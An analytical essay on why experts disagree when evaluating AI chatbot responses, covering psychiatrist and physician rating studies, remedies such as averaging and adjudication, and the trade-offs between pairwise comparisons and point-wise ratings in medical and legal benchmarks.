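The psychiatrists' scores on boundaries were much less consistent than that, but severity explains much of their negative alpha too. By a rough estimate from the published means and distributions, differences in severity account for about two thirds of the variance in these scores, assuming that Rater B's scores varied about as much as Rater A's. The ICC for the same scores was low but positive (0.087), which is also evidence against systematic opposition, because it would have been negative if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the responses in opposite orders.

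### Which way the harm scales run

The article describes its two harm scales in contradictory ways. In the rubric, 5 is the best score, meaning "No foreseeable harm" on the severity scale and no likelihood that the user would act on harmful content on the other. But the discussion of the results treats a higher score as more harm. On that basis, Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as consistently strict, finding the responses more dangerous and less helpful than the other two raters did.

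The rubric's version is almost certainly right. The psychiatrists saw its descriptions on screen as they rated. If a 5 meant the most harm, Rater C's average of 4.73 for severity would mean that typical responses from these models were likely to cause death or irreversible injury. The researchers also averaged all eight criteria for each rater without reversing any, which makes sense only if 5 is the best score on every criterion.

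Rater C therefore saw the least harm of the three and Rater B the most. Rater C was lenient about harm but very demanding about boundaries and empathy. Rater A put safety first, yet found less harm than Rater B, who put engagement first. The psychiatrists may have described their priorities accurately, but readers could not have predicted the harm scores from those descriptions.

### Would more psychiatrists help?

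Jafari and colleagues write that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve this kind of disagreement. As a statement about reliability, this is wrong. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 10 psychiatrists would reach 0.80 for active listening, and the average of 42 would reach it for boundaries. (These numbers are very rough. The published interval for the boundaries ICC, 0.051 to 0.123, is too narrow to include the uncertainty from having only three raters.)

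Their claim is more convincing when applied to what an average rating means. If half of all psychiatrists would give a response a 4 and the other half a 2, a panel of 100 would reliably give it an average very close to 3, even though no psychiatrist would rate it a 3.

A larger panel would still help by showing how many psychiatrists hold each position. In this study, one in three held the strict view of boundaries. Even if the three were a random sample, the true share could be between about 1% and 90%. If 10 out of 30 held that view, the range would be about 17% to 53%. Three raters are too few to show whether half the profession shares Rater C's view or almost nobody does, and the difference matters a great deal. The researchers call their result an existence proof and want other panels to repeat the study.

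### HealthBench: 60,896 judgements by physicians

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing AI models, provides much more data on disagreement. Physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, such as one about referring emergencies or asking for missing information, and could answer only "met" or "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases that each paired one response with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

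A statistical model split the variance in the judgements into three parts:

- differences in how lenient the physicians were: 2.4%
- differences in how often responses met each criterion: 15.8%
- everything else: 81.8%

General leniency mattered far less here than among the three psychiatrists, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion leaves less room for it. Adding a term for each physician's habits on each criterion did not change the 81.8%, so most of the disagreement doesn't seem to come from physicians who are always strict about one thing, as Rater C was about boundaries.

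Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it also includes differences between the cases themselves, because their model has no term for the individual case. If every physician agrees that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference still counts as part of the 81.8%.

The published figures make it possible to estimate how much of the remainder is disagreement. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed 22.0% of the time, and 77% of all judgements were "met". Two judgements picked at random from the whole dataset would differ whenever one is "met" and the other is not:

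expected disagreement = 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354

alpha = 1 − 0.220 / 0.354 = 0.38

So physicians judging the same case share about 38% of the variance. The criteria account for 16 points of that, which leaves about 22 points for real differences between responses. Those 22 points fall within the 81.8% that the analysis treats as noise, so roughly a quarter of that share is probably information about quality. The other 60 points, still the largest part, are disagreement about particular cases. An alpha of 0.38 also suggests weaker agreement than "physicians agree 78% of the time", although both describe the same data.

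#### Missing information and medical uncertainty

A separate group of physicians had recorded the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations, so cases in which the user left something out can be compared with cases in which medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Share with disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
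| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a response should say so, but when a message leaves out the patient's age or other symptoms, each physician has to imagine them. Rater B made the same point about the psychiatrists' task, saying, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

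Experts who make no errors and share the same standards will still give different scores if they have different patients in mind. This may explain some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues attribute to philosophy, since their psychiatrists saw only one message and one response.

Missing or unclear information has a larger effect on disagreement than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They play down the effect because it explains only 3.4% of the variation in whether a case is disputed. But about 94% of the cases had only two physicians, so whether a particular case ends in a dispute depends heavily on chance, and no predictor could explain most of the variation. If the cases with missing or unclear information had been disputed as rarely as the others, the share of disputed cases in this part of the dataset would have fallen from 19% to 13%, or by almost a third. This is an upper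 estimate of what better information could achieve, because the conversations weren't assigned to the three groups at random and may have differed in other ways, including which criteria the physicians applied.

### Criteria that different experts can apply

Two groups of studies suggest that rewriting the criteria makes a large difference to how much experts disagree, which would be surprising if their disagreement came mainly from incompatible philosophies.

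Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts rate how people supported someone with a personal problem. On one set of conversations, the experts agreed well about whether the supporter explored the other person's experiences (median weighted kappa of 0.76), but much less about whether the supporter communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). They used the same three-point scale for both. Raters can easily spot a question in a text, but they have to infer whether a reply conveys understanding.

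The other evidence concerns chatbots and suicide risk, the kind of material on which the psychiatrists did badly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six experienced clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They answered 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis resource, and fixed rules turned the answers into one of four verdicts on each of five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77.

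In an earlier trial of the same project, two clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). The developers blamed limited training and unclear answer options. The equivalent figure in the later study was 17%, but the conversations and rating options had also changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the wording and how much from the training.

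Bentley and colleagues and all six clinicians work for or with the company that develops the test, and such a group may share habits that outsiders don't. The agreement figure of 0.77 also pools the five aspects of safety, which can raise agreement in the same way as pooling the eight statements in the hospital-alert study. Even with these rules, in 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

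The later rubric also settled the question that divided Raters A and C. A chatbot that fails to say it is an AI is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm", whatever the individual clinician thinks. Rater C could follow that rule perfectly and still consider it wrong. High agreement on such a scale shows that clinicians can apply a standard chosen by the rubric's writers.

### Remedies and what they conceal

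Averaging works best when the disagreement is occasion noise, or when the same raters compare two systems and only the difference matters. Even then, it can hide how little one expert affects the ranking. Rater C, the strictest psychiatrist, gave nearly every response the same low score on boundaries, which lowers all the averages but leaves their order almost entirely to Raters A and B. Averaging causes a different problem when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a response that is still mildly over-directive, a description that may not match either psychiatrist's judgment.

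#### Discussion to consensus

Discussion is most useful when raters have understood a question differently. In *FactPICO* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, evaluators talked through documents they had strongly disagreed on. Afterwards, they agreed more on 15 documents they had not discussed, so what they learned carried over.

But people in one discussion may agree on a reading that another group would not reach. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four simulated meetings of the US National Institutes of Health, each covering many of the same grant applications. After discussion, alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels but fell from 0.23 to −0.05 between them.

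Both changes should be discounted somewhat. Panel members were expected to stay within the range of scores that the three assigned reviewers announced, which alone raises agreement within a panel. The panels also discussed only the better half of their applications, and a narrower range of quality lowers alpha. But on the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, though the evidence for that growth is borderline (p = 0.051). *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes the same pattern in earlier research, with agreement rising within groups but not improving between them.

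The transcripts show how quickly scores can change during discussion. In one meeting, three reviewers had each announced a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chair remarked that the concerns raised were serious and that a 4 was a very high score, and all three changed to 5. Three panels gave another application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion, and 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0 after it. Anyone who saw only one panel's final scores would have seen agreement and missed the disagreement between panels. Researchers who use discussion should therefore also publish the scores from before it, and ideally have a second group discuss the same material.

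#### Adjudication

In adjudication, another expert decides the disputed cases. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) illustrates when this works well. Two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist examined the same records wherever they differed. The haematologist also noted whether each disagreement could have changed a clinical decision, which is more useful than the number of disagreements alone.

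A careful third reader can often find a mistake by checking the patient's record, but no such record shows how often a chatbot should mention that it is an AI. Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would require one psychiatrist to give up a defensible position. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The adjudicator's verdict is only as reliable as one rater's judgement, although it is reported as the correct answer. Hard questions can also be left out of the results. In the myeloma study, the researchers excluded questions that both annotators, or the adjudicator, declined to answer.

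#### Clearer context

The HealthBench results suggest telling raters more about the user and the situation. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested this on vague queries to language models and found that adding context raised agreement among human evaluators by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it doesn't depend on pressuring anyone to give up an opinion.

The drawback is that real users leave things out. A chatbot that does well when given the patient's age, history and medication may do badly with the messages people usually send, where a good response often starts by asking for those details. One solution is to give the extra information to the raters but not to the chatbot. The raters would then all have the same patient in mind, and could still judge how well the chatbot responded without that information.

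#### Reporting each expert separately

Reporting each expert's results separately preserves the disagreement that the other remedies remove. The table of the psychiatrists' mean scores shows that Rater C differs from the others on boundaries and empathy but not in general, which an average across the raters would have hidden. Jafari and colleagues also recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they rate anything. This would make the interview evidence much stronger, because researchers could then test whether the standard a psychiatrist declared in advance predicts that psychiatrist's scores.

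Reporting each expert's scores separately also has problems. With one expert per outlook, readers can't distinguish a school of thought from a personal quirk or a misread scale, and they can pick whichever expert supports the view they already hold. Someone also still has to decide whether to release the chatbot. An inexpensive safeguard is to include 20 or 30 of the same responses in a later batch, a few weeks on, without telling the experts. If Rater C gives them a 2 again, the standard is real and the team has to decide whether to adopt it. If the scores vary widely, the team can reasonably average them.

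## What a comparison gains and loses

Rater C, the psychiatrist who gave 332 of 360 chatbot responses a 2 on boundaries, provided almost no information about which of those responses handled boundaries better. If the researchers had shown two responses at a time and asked which was better, Rater C would have had to choose. The usual argument for pairwise comparisons has four steps:

1. Raters use scales differently, and a comparison removes those differences.
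2. People can tell which of two things is better more accurately than they can place one thing on a scale.
3. Comparisons are therefore more reliable than ratings.
4. They therefore measure quality better.

### How wins become numbers

A single comparison only produces a winner, so analysts need a model to turn many wins into a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone's starting point was that the same person judges the same thing differently on different occasions. Each suggestion has a typical value, and a rater's impressions of it vary around that value in a bell curve. The rater picks whichever suggestion makes the better impression at that moment. The closer the typical values are, the more often the weaker suggestion wins, so the win rate shows how far apart they are:

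S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the typical values of the rater's impressions, and σ_A and σ_B measure how much the impressions vary. The correlation r is positive if a generous mood improves the rater's impression of both suggestions. x is the win rate converted to standard deviations on a bell curve, so it is 0 for a 50% win rate and 0.44 for 67%. In the simplest version, both suggestions have a σ of 1 and r is 0, so a 67% win rate means that S_A and S_B differ by 0.44 × 1.41 = 0.62. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling".

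Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that is easier to calculate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the values of the two suggestions. Solving for the difference gives a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)), so if A beats B 67% of the time, the difference is ln(0.67 / 0.33), or about 0.7. Thurstone's 0.62 is in different units. If B also beats C 67% of the time, A's value is about 1.4 above C's in the model, which predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

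Only differences matter in this formula. Adding 10 to both a and b changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero.

### Severity also cancels in ratings

Tom is a harsh rater, but if he compares suggestions A and D, his harshness applies to both and can't affect which one wins. The same thing happens when he rates both and an analyst subtracts the scores. In the score model from the first section, his severity r_j appears in both scores and drops out:

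(μ + q_A + r_j + e_Aj) − (μ + q_D + r_j + e_Dj) = q_A − q_D + e_Aj − e_Dj

Comparisons have an advantage when raters see different suggestions. If Tom compares A with B while Eva compares C with D, neither rater's severity affects the results, but it would distort their scores if they rated each suggestion separately.

Some raters also spread their scores more widely than others. Subtraction doesn't remove this difference, but using a comparison or dividing each rater's scores by their spread does. Neither ratings nor comparisons remove differences in taste, such as Eva preferring C to B while Tom prefers B to C.

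In a crossed design, comparisons have little advantage over suitably adjusted ratings unless people discriminate more finely when they compare. Comparisons might have helped with Rater C, since no adjustment can recover differences from 332 identical scores. But if Rater C saw no difference between two responses, forcing a choice would only have added random choices to the data.

### Do people compare better than they score?

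Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Others saw the items in pairs and chose the larger or better one. The researchers then used the numbers to order the items and counted how often each method got a pair wrong, treating a tie as half an error.

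| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

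Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in all five tasks with right answers. But the other two tasks, which had no right answers, are more like rating AI suggestions. Workers judging advertising taglines disagreed with each other 29% of the time when comparing and 31% of the time when scoring. For the relevance of search results, the figures were 22% and 27%. These differences are much smaller than those for circles or distances.

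The hospital-alert suggestions were also short enough to read together, unlike a pair of legal briefs. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, point out that Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost instantly, such as handwriting samples. Someone comparing two long texts has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on an internal standard, which comparisons are supposed to avoid.

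Studies of experienced examiners have mostly found no advantage for comparisons. Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, took pairs of exam scripts that examiners had compared directly and tested whether the examiners' choice or the higher original mark better predicted the students' results on other parts of the same qualification. The marks did better in 16 of 20 data sets. Many of these data sets overlap, but the marks also did better in six of the eight exams the data came from. This is surprising because different examiners had usually marked the two scripts, so differences in how severely they marked should have put the marks at a disadvantage.

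The marks may have had an advantage of their own, because the examiners had followed a detailed mark scheme and their marks were used to predict other marks. Gill notes that an earlier study found the opposite when examiners had no mark scheme. But the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues ordered AI-written work much more accurately by comparing it than by scoring it against checklists, so a detailed scoring guide doesn't always make scoring as accurate as comparison.

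Comparisons may seem better than scores partly because a score records so little. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), language models scored political texts from 1 to 9, but their scores bunched around a few numbers. Pairwise comparisons by the same models measured the texts better. But when the researchers averaged all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, direct scoring did as well as comparisons or better. The probabilities reflected differences between texts that were lost in a single whole number. Human experts' scores may also lose such differences, as when an expert gives two suggestions a 4 but prefers one of them.

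### Are comparisons more reliable?

Comparison studies often report high reliability. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 exercises in which reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. But each text in such studies is usually compared many times, whereas an examiner may mark it only once, and more judgements raise reliability in either format.

Benton and Gallacher tested both formats with equal numbers of judgements in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018). Sixteen experienced markers had compared randomly chosen pairs from 150 English essays by 16-year-olds, and 17 others had marked every essay. They recreated each comparison from the marks by checking which of the two essays a marker had scored higher. They then measured how well each method's results matched the students' other English grades.

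| Method | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with language coursework | Correlation with literature grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for severity and spread | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons (about 13 per essay) | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons recreated from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

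Recreated comparisons predicted the other grades about as well as real ones, so seeing two essays side by side did not noticeably improve judgement. Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparisons work because they collect many judgements quickly and combine them with a statistical model. Comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes, while marking one took about 7. Even so, two adjusted marks per essay did as well as 13 comparisons and took less time. The marking times are rough because they come from a questionnaire, and with about 125 students, the small differences between correlations could be due to chance.

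Comparison also has less of a speed advantage for technical material. The examiners spent about as long on each pair as it takes to read two essays. A pharmacist needs more time to find out whether "etanerfigut" exists, and a comparison gives them two suggestions to check.

### Reliable about what?

Even a highly reliable set of comparisons may measure something other than quality. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which students and teachers compared pupils' accounts of a chemistry experiment. Students valued factual recall and teachers valued scientific explanation, but both groups' results were highly reliable (0.89 and 0.87). Comparisons also would not have corrected the cardiologists' shared error about extra heartbeats.

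Some advocates argue that agreement among experts is the best evidence of validity, but others disagree. Jones and Inglis (2023) accept that researchers have to test validity, and they summarize their own group's tests in *The validity of comparative judgement*. When judges compared secondary students' written answers in mathematics, the students' numeracy scores predicted the results but their writing scores did not. In a study of primary school pupils, both scores predicted the results. This suggests that good writing can affect comparisons meant to assess mathematics, much as polish might help a chatbot's answer to a medical question.

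There is no good evidence that qualities such as length and fluency always influence comparisons more than ratings. Benton and Gallacher found that essay length was related to comparison results in much the same way as it was to marks. But rating accuracy separately at least makes an expert consider it, whereas an expert asked which answer is "better" can choose the more fluent one without checking whether either is accurate.

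### The better of two unsafe suggestions

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot what to do about a sore knee. Suggestion A is to take ibuprofen for two days, and suggestion B is to take it for two weeks. Both increase the risk of serious bleeding. Ten pharmacists compare them, and all choose A because two days is less dangerous.

A has won every comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, no finite difference produces a 100% win rate, so without a correction the model places A infinitely far above B. But A is unsafe. On a safety scale from 1 to 5, the pharmacists might have given A a 2 and B a 1, both below a threshold of 4. Adding pharmacists or more unsafe suggestions would not reveal the problem, because the Bradley–Terry scale has no point that means "safe".

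For the same reason, a chatbot can beat its predecessor in every comparison and still not be fit for use.

### New suggestions and missing reasons

The lack of a fixed zero also makes it hard to add new suggestions later. Suppose a team compares one set in January and another in June, and the best suggestion in each has a value of 1.2. The two values can't be compared, because each depends on the other suggestions in its set. To link the sets, the team has to include some of January's suggestions in June's comparisons. If one of them had a value of 0.5 in January and −0.3 in June, the team would add 0.8 to all of June's values, which would put June's best suggestion at 2.0 on the January scale. As with links between raters, one shared suggestion is too few to rely on. Ratings carry over more easily from one set to the next if the scale has a written description for each point, although new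 raters may still be harsher than the earlier ones.

A comparison also leaves out the reasons for the choice. The comments in the alert study exposed the invented drug, but a record that the suggestion beat four others would not have. Kelly and colleagues raise a similar problem with exams, where a student who loses a university place because of comparisons can't be told which part of the work fell short. They quote one advocate's answer that examiners can collect more comparisons if a student appeals. That may make the result more precise, but it doesn't explain it.

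Researchers can ask for a reason with each choice or have experts compare accuracy and clarity separately, but either uses some of the time that comparisons save. Jones and Inglis describe surveys in which judges explained afterwards what had influenced them. Expert judges of one mathematics exam named originality and formal notation as positives, and errors and untidy presentation as negatives. Their answers show what they valued in general, but not what was wrong with any particular answer in the exam.

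### How many comparisons?

Each clinician makes 65 ratings to rate the 65 hospital-alert suggestions one at a time. Comparing every pair would take 65 × 64 / 2 = 2,080 comparisons. Doubling the suggestions to 130 would double the ratings but roughly quadruple the comparisons, to 8,385.

Most of those pairs make little sense because they would compare suggestions on unrelated topics, such as vaccines and eye drops. Comparing only suggestions for the same alert would leave about 270 pairs if the 65 suggestions were spread evenly over the seven alerts. But this would produce seven separate scales, which the researchers could not have used to list the 20 best suggestions overall.

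Sampling reduces the work further. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 data sets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each comparison involves two suggestions, so 65 suggestions need 65 × 10 / 2 = 325 comparisons. Divided among five clinicians, that is 65 each, the same as the number of ratings, but with two suggestions to read each time. The sampled pairs must also connect all the suggestions, directly or through others, or the result is again several separate scales.

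Ranking texts in small groups takes less reading than comparing them in separate pairs. In some of the studies that Gill reanalysed, examiners put four scripts in order, which gives six paired comparisons from four texts. The six results are not independent, though, because misreading one script can affect three of them.

When the aim is to compare two systems, direct comparison takes half as many judgements as rating. With two chatbots and 30 tasks, each expert makes 30 comparisons or gives 60 ratings. With many systems, comparing every pair takes more judgements than rating. In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, Belz and Kow compared 11 sources of weather forecasts, which make 55 pairs. With 22 forecast dates, this took 1,210 comparisons, while their rating experiment took 484 ratings. In another experiment, they compared every system only with a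 human-written text, which took 300 comparisons, the same as the number of ratings.

### Why adaptive pairing can mislead

Comparing an excellent suggestion with a terrible one is mostly a waste of an expert's time because the result is obvious. In adaptive comparison, software uses the results so far to pair suggestions that seem close in quality. Pairing them this way can make the results look far more reliable than they are. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which random data produced reliabilities above 0.8.

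If raters toss a coin for every choice, a suggestion can still win its first four comparisons and get a high value. With random pairing, it then meets all kinds of opponents, wins about half the time and drifts back towards the middle. With adaptive pairing, it mostly meets other suggestions that have been lucky. It still wins about half the time, but its value stays high because its opponents have high values too. Adaptive pairing therefore leaves the values widely spread, and the usual formula, scale separation reliability, counts much of that spread as real differences in quality.

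In Benton and Gallacher's study of student essays, for example, adaptive comparisons had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random ones, but predicted the students' other grades slightly less well. Random pairing does not solve everything, because *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* notes that the same statistic can also be too high when raters have different standards, as the three psychiatrists did. A better check is to divide the raters into two groups that make their comparisons separately, build a scale from each group's choices, and see how closely the two scales match.

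### Combining the two formats

In side-by-side scoring, an expert sees two suggestions together and scores each one. The warfarin suggestions would get a 2 and a 1, which shows that A is better but neither is acceptable. The drawback is the contrast effect, in which a mediocre suggestion might get a 4 next to a terrible one and a 3 next to a good one.

With graded preference, the expert also indicates how much better the winner is. Belz and Kow used a slider that started in the middle, and raters without a preference had to tick a box to confirm that they had none. A slider records more than a plain choice, but raters can differ in how far they move it. In the experiment with human-written texts, raters differed significantly in their average preferences for fluency, whereas other raters, who gave ratings instead of preferences, had not differed significantly in their average fluency scores.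 Some raters may have favoured the human text more strongly than others did.

The simplest addition to a comparison is an "unacceptable" option. It works best as a separate question about each suggestion, because a single "neither is acceptable" button would not record which of the two is less dangerous. But judging whether a suggestion is acceptable is a point-wise rating on a two-point scale, so the rater's severity matters again.

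A team can also set a threshold by including a benchmark, such as a suggestion it has already agreed is only just good enough to adopt. Suggestions that reliably beat the benchmark pass, and reusing it in later rounds helps link new sets to old ones. The team still has to judge the benchmark without a comparison, but only once, so it can take more time and consult more experts than it could for each of 65 suggestions. A benchmark is not enough to ensure safety, because a suggestion could beat it on clarity and still contain a dangerous dose. The experts should check each suggestion for dangerous errors before comparing any.

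## Experiments that used both formats

The fairest way to choose between ratings and comparisons is to have the same experts use both on the same suggestions, then check which format more accurately reflects the suggestions' quality. That check needs a separate measure of quality, because if either format's results defined quality, that format would win by definition. In their legal study, *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity by having a language model write answers of deliberately different quality.

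### Thirty legal tasks with an intended order

The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One was to write an indemnification clause more favourable to the client, and another was to write questions for potential jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer. Its instructions listed six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 answers for each task and level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

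As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare answers from neighbouring quality levels. It preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good answers to intermediate ones in 67. Other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted differences subtle enough to make the lawyers' task hard.

Each of the 51 lawyers received the tasks in random order and switched format with every task. For one task, they scored an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer against a checklist. For the next, they compared three such answers in pairs and could not declare a tie. No lawyer used both formats on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 comparisons.

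Comparisons were clearly better than scores at separating the levels. The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. When a lawyer scored two answers to the same task, the one from the higher level got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

The median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median checklist took 4.7. Each task had three answers, which make three pairs, so both formats needed three judgements per task. With more answers per task, there would have been more pairs than answers, and comparisons would have saved less time.

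### From 66.9% to 0.908

Yang and colleagues also report that the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklists. This gap looks far larger than the one between 66.9% and 54.2%, but both come from the same judgements.

Part of the reason is that the two measures have different scales. A lawyer who guesses gets 50% of pairs right on average but has an average rank correlation of 0. If we rescale the percentages so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, 66.9% becomes (66.9 − 50) / 50 = 0.34, and 54.2% becomes 0.08.

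Pooling the judgements explains the rest. For each task, the researchers first combined all the lawyers' judgements, using a Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons and an average for the checklist scores. They then correlated the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order. A perfect match gives a correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5.

About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels for each task. If each is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority will be right about 64% of the time, so taking the majority helps the better format much more.

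| | Comparisons | Checklists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single judgements in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| The same, with guessing as 0 and perfection as 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 91% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |

The three most junior lawyers, who had no more than three years' experience, chose the higher-level answer in 74.6% of their comparisons, more often than the group as a whole. But their rank correlation was only 0.571, because there were so few judgements for each task.

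The relevant figure depends on how many lawyers will judge. A benchmark that pools judgments from 17 lawyers per pair might reach a correlation of around 0.9. A firm that asks three lawyers which of two memos is better would get the intended answer about 74% of the time, by the same majority calculation.

Using more lawyers might not have fixed the checklists' poor results. The pooled scores put two quality levels in the intended order 57% of the time, which can't be distinguished from chance with only 30 tasks. If a checklist gives excellent and intermediate answers almost the same expected score, collecting more scores only gives a more precise estimate of that small difference.

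### Longer answers

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers matched it far less often, so they weren't simply choosing the longer answer, but length could still have influenced them.

To measure how much length affected the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of them to redo 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent answer in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version, which was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the replacement had about 3,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

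Suppose that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, both in percentage points:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

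With length balanced, excellent answers would win 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for checklists. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 57.0% comes from only 12 lawyers and leaves out pairs of good and intermediate answers, and nobody tested how length affects the checklist scores. Even so, much of the advantage of comparisons in this study may come from lawyers favouring the longer answer.

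Such a preference isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and a model that has to write three times as much may add useful analysis. The experiment can't show whether the replacement won because of better content or only because it was longer.

### Checklists that rarely told answers apart

The two formats also differed in the kind of judgment they required, as well as in the number of answers shown. Lawyers who compared answers gave an overall verdict, while lawyers who scored them filled in a checklist of 2 to 26 criteria written for the task. The lawyers who scored did not also give each answer a single overall score, so the effect of comparing can't be separated from the effect of judging the answer as a whole. It is therefore unclear whether comparisons beat point-wise rating in general or only these checklists.

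The checklists did little to distinguish excellent answers from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the two criterion by criterion, both received the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer got more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. On a 12-criterion checklist, about nine criteria would tie, and the difference in total score would depend on the other three.

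A likely explanation for this is that the checklists mostly check whether an answer contains something. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five checklists and found that 67 matched one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, mostly completeness. If a criterion only checks whether the answer mentions a clause, a better analysis of that clause earns no extra points. The result was not due to every answer getting nearly full marks, since the total scores were widely spread. Deductions for errors don't explain it either, as removing them hardly changed the results.

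A different kind of rating might have done better, since essay marks held up well against comparisons in Benton and Gallacher's study.

The intended order is also open to question. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this difference could be chance. But if the most experienced lawyers see little difference between the levels, matching the intended order is not obviously a sign of good judgement. The order reflects what the researchers asked Claude to write. They also used GPT-5.4's comparisons to confirm that the levels differed, which may have favoured differences that are easier to see when answers are compared.

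### Preferred answers and safe answers

Ratings should be better than comparisons for judging whether an answer is safe, since an unsafe answer can still win a comparison. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using data from MOOVE, an online platform for testing medical AI. Clinicians on MOOVE see two answers to the same question without knowing which models wrote them. They choose the better one and rate answers on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, from −2 to +2, where a negative rating means a clinically meaningful failure. The data contain 26,804 comparisons and more than 376,000 criterion ratings from at least 736 clinicians.

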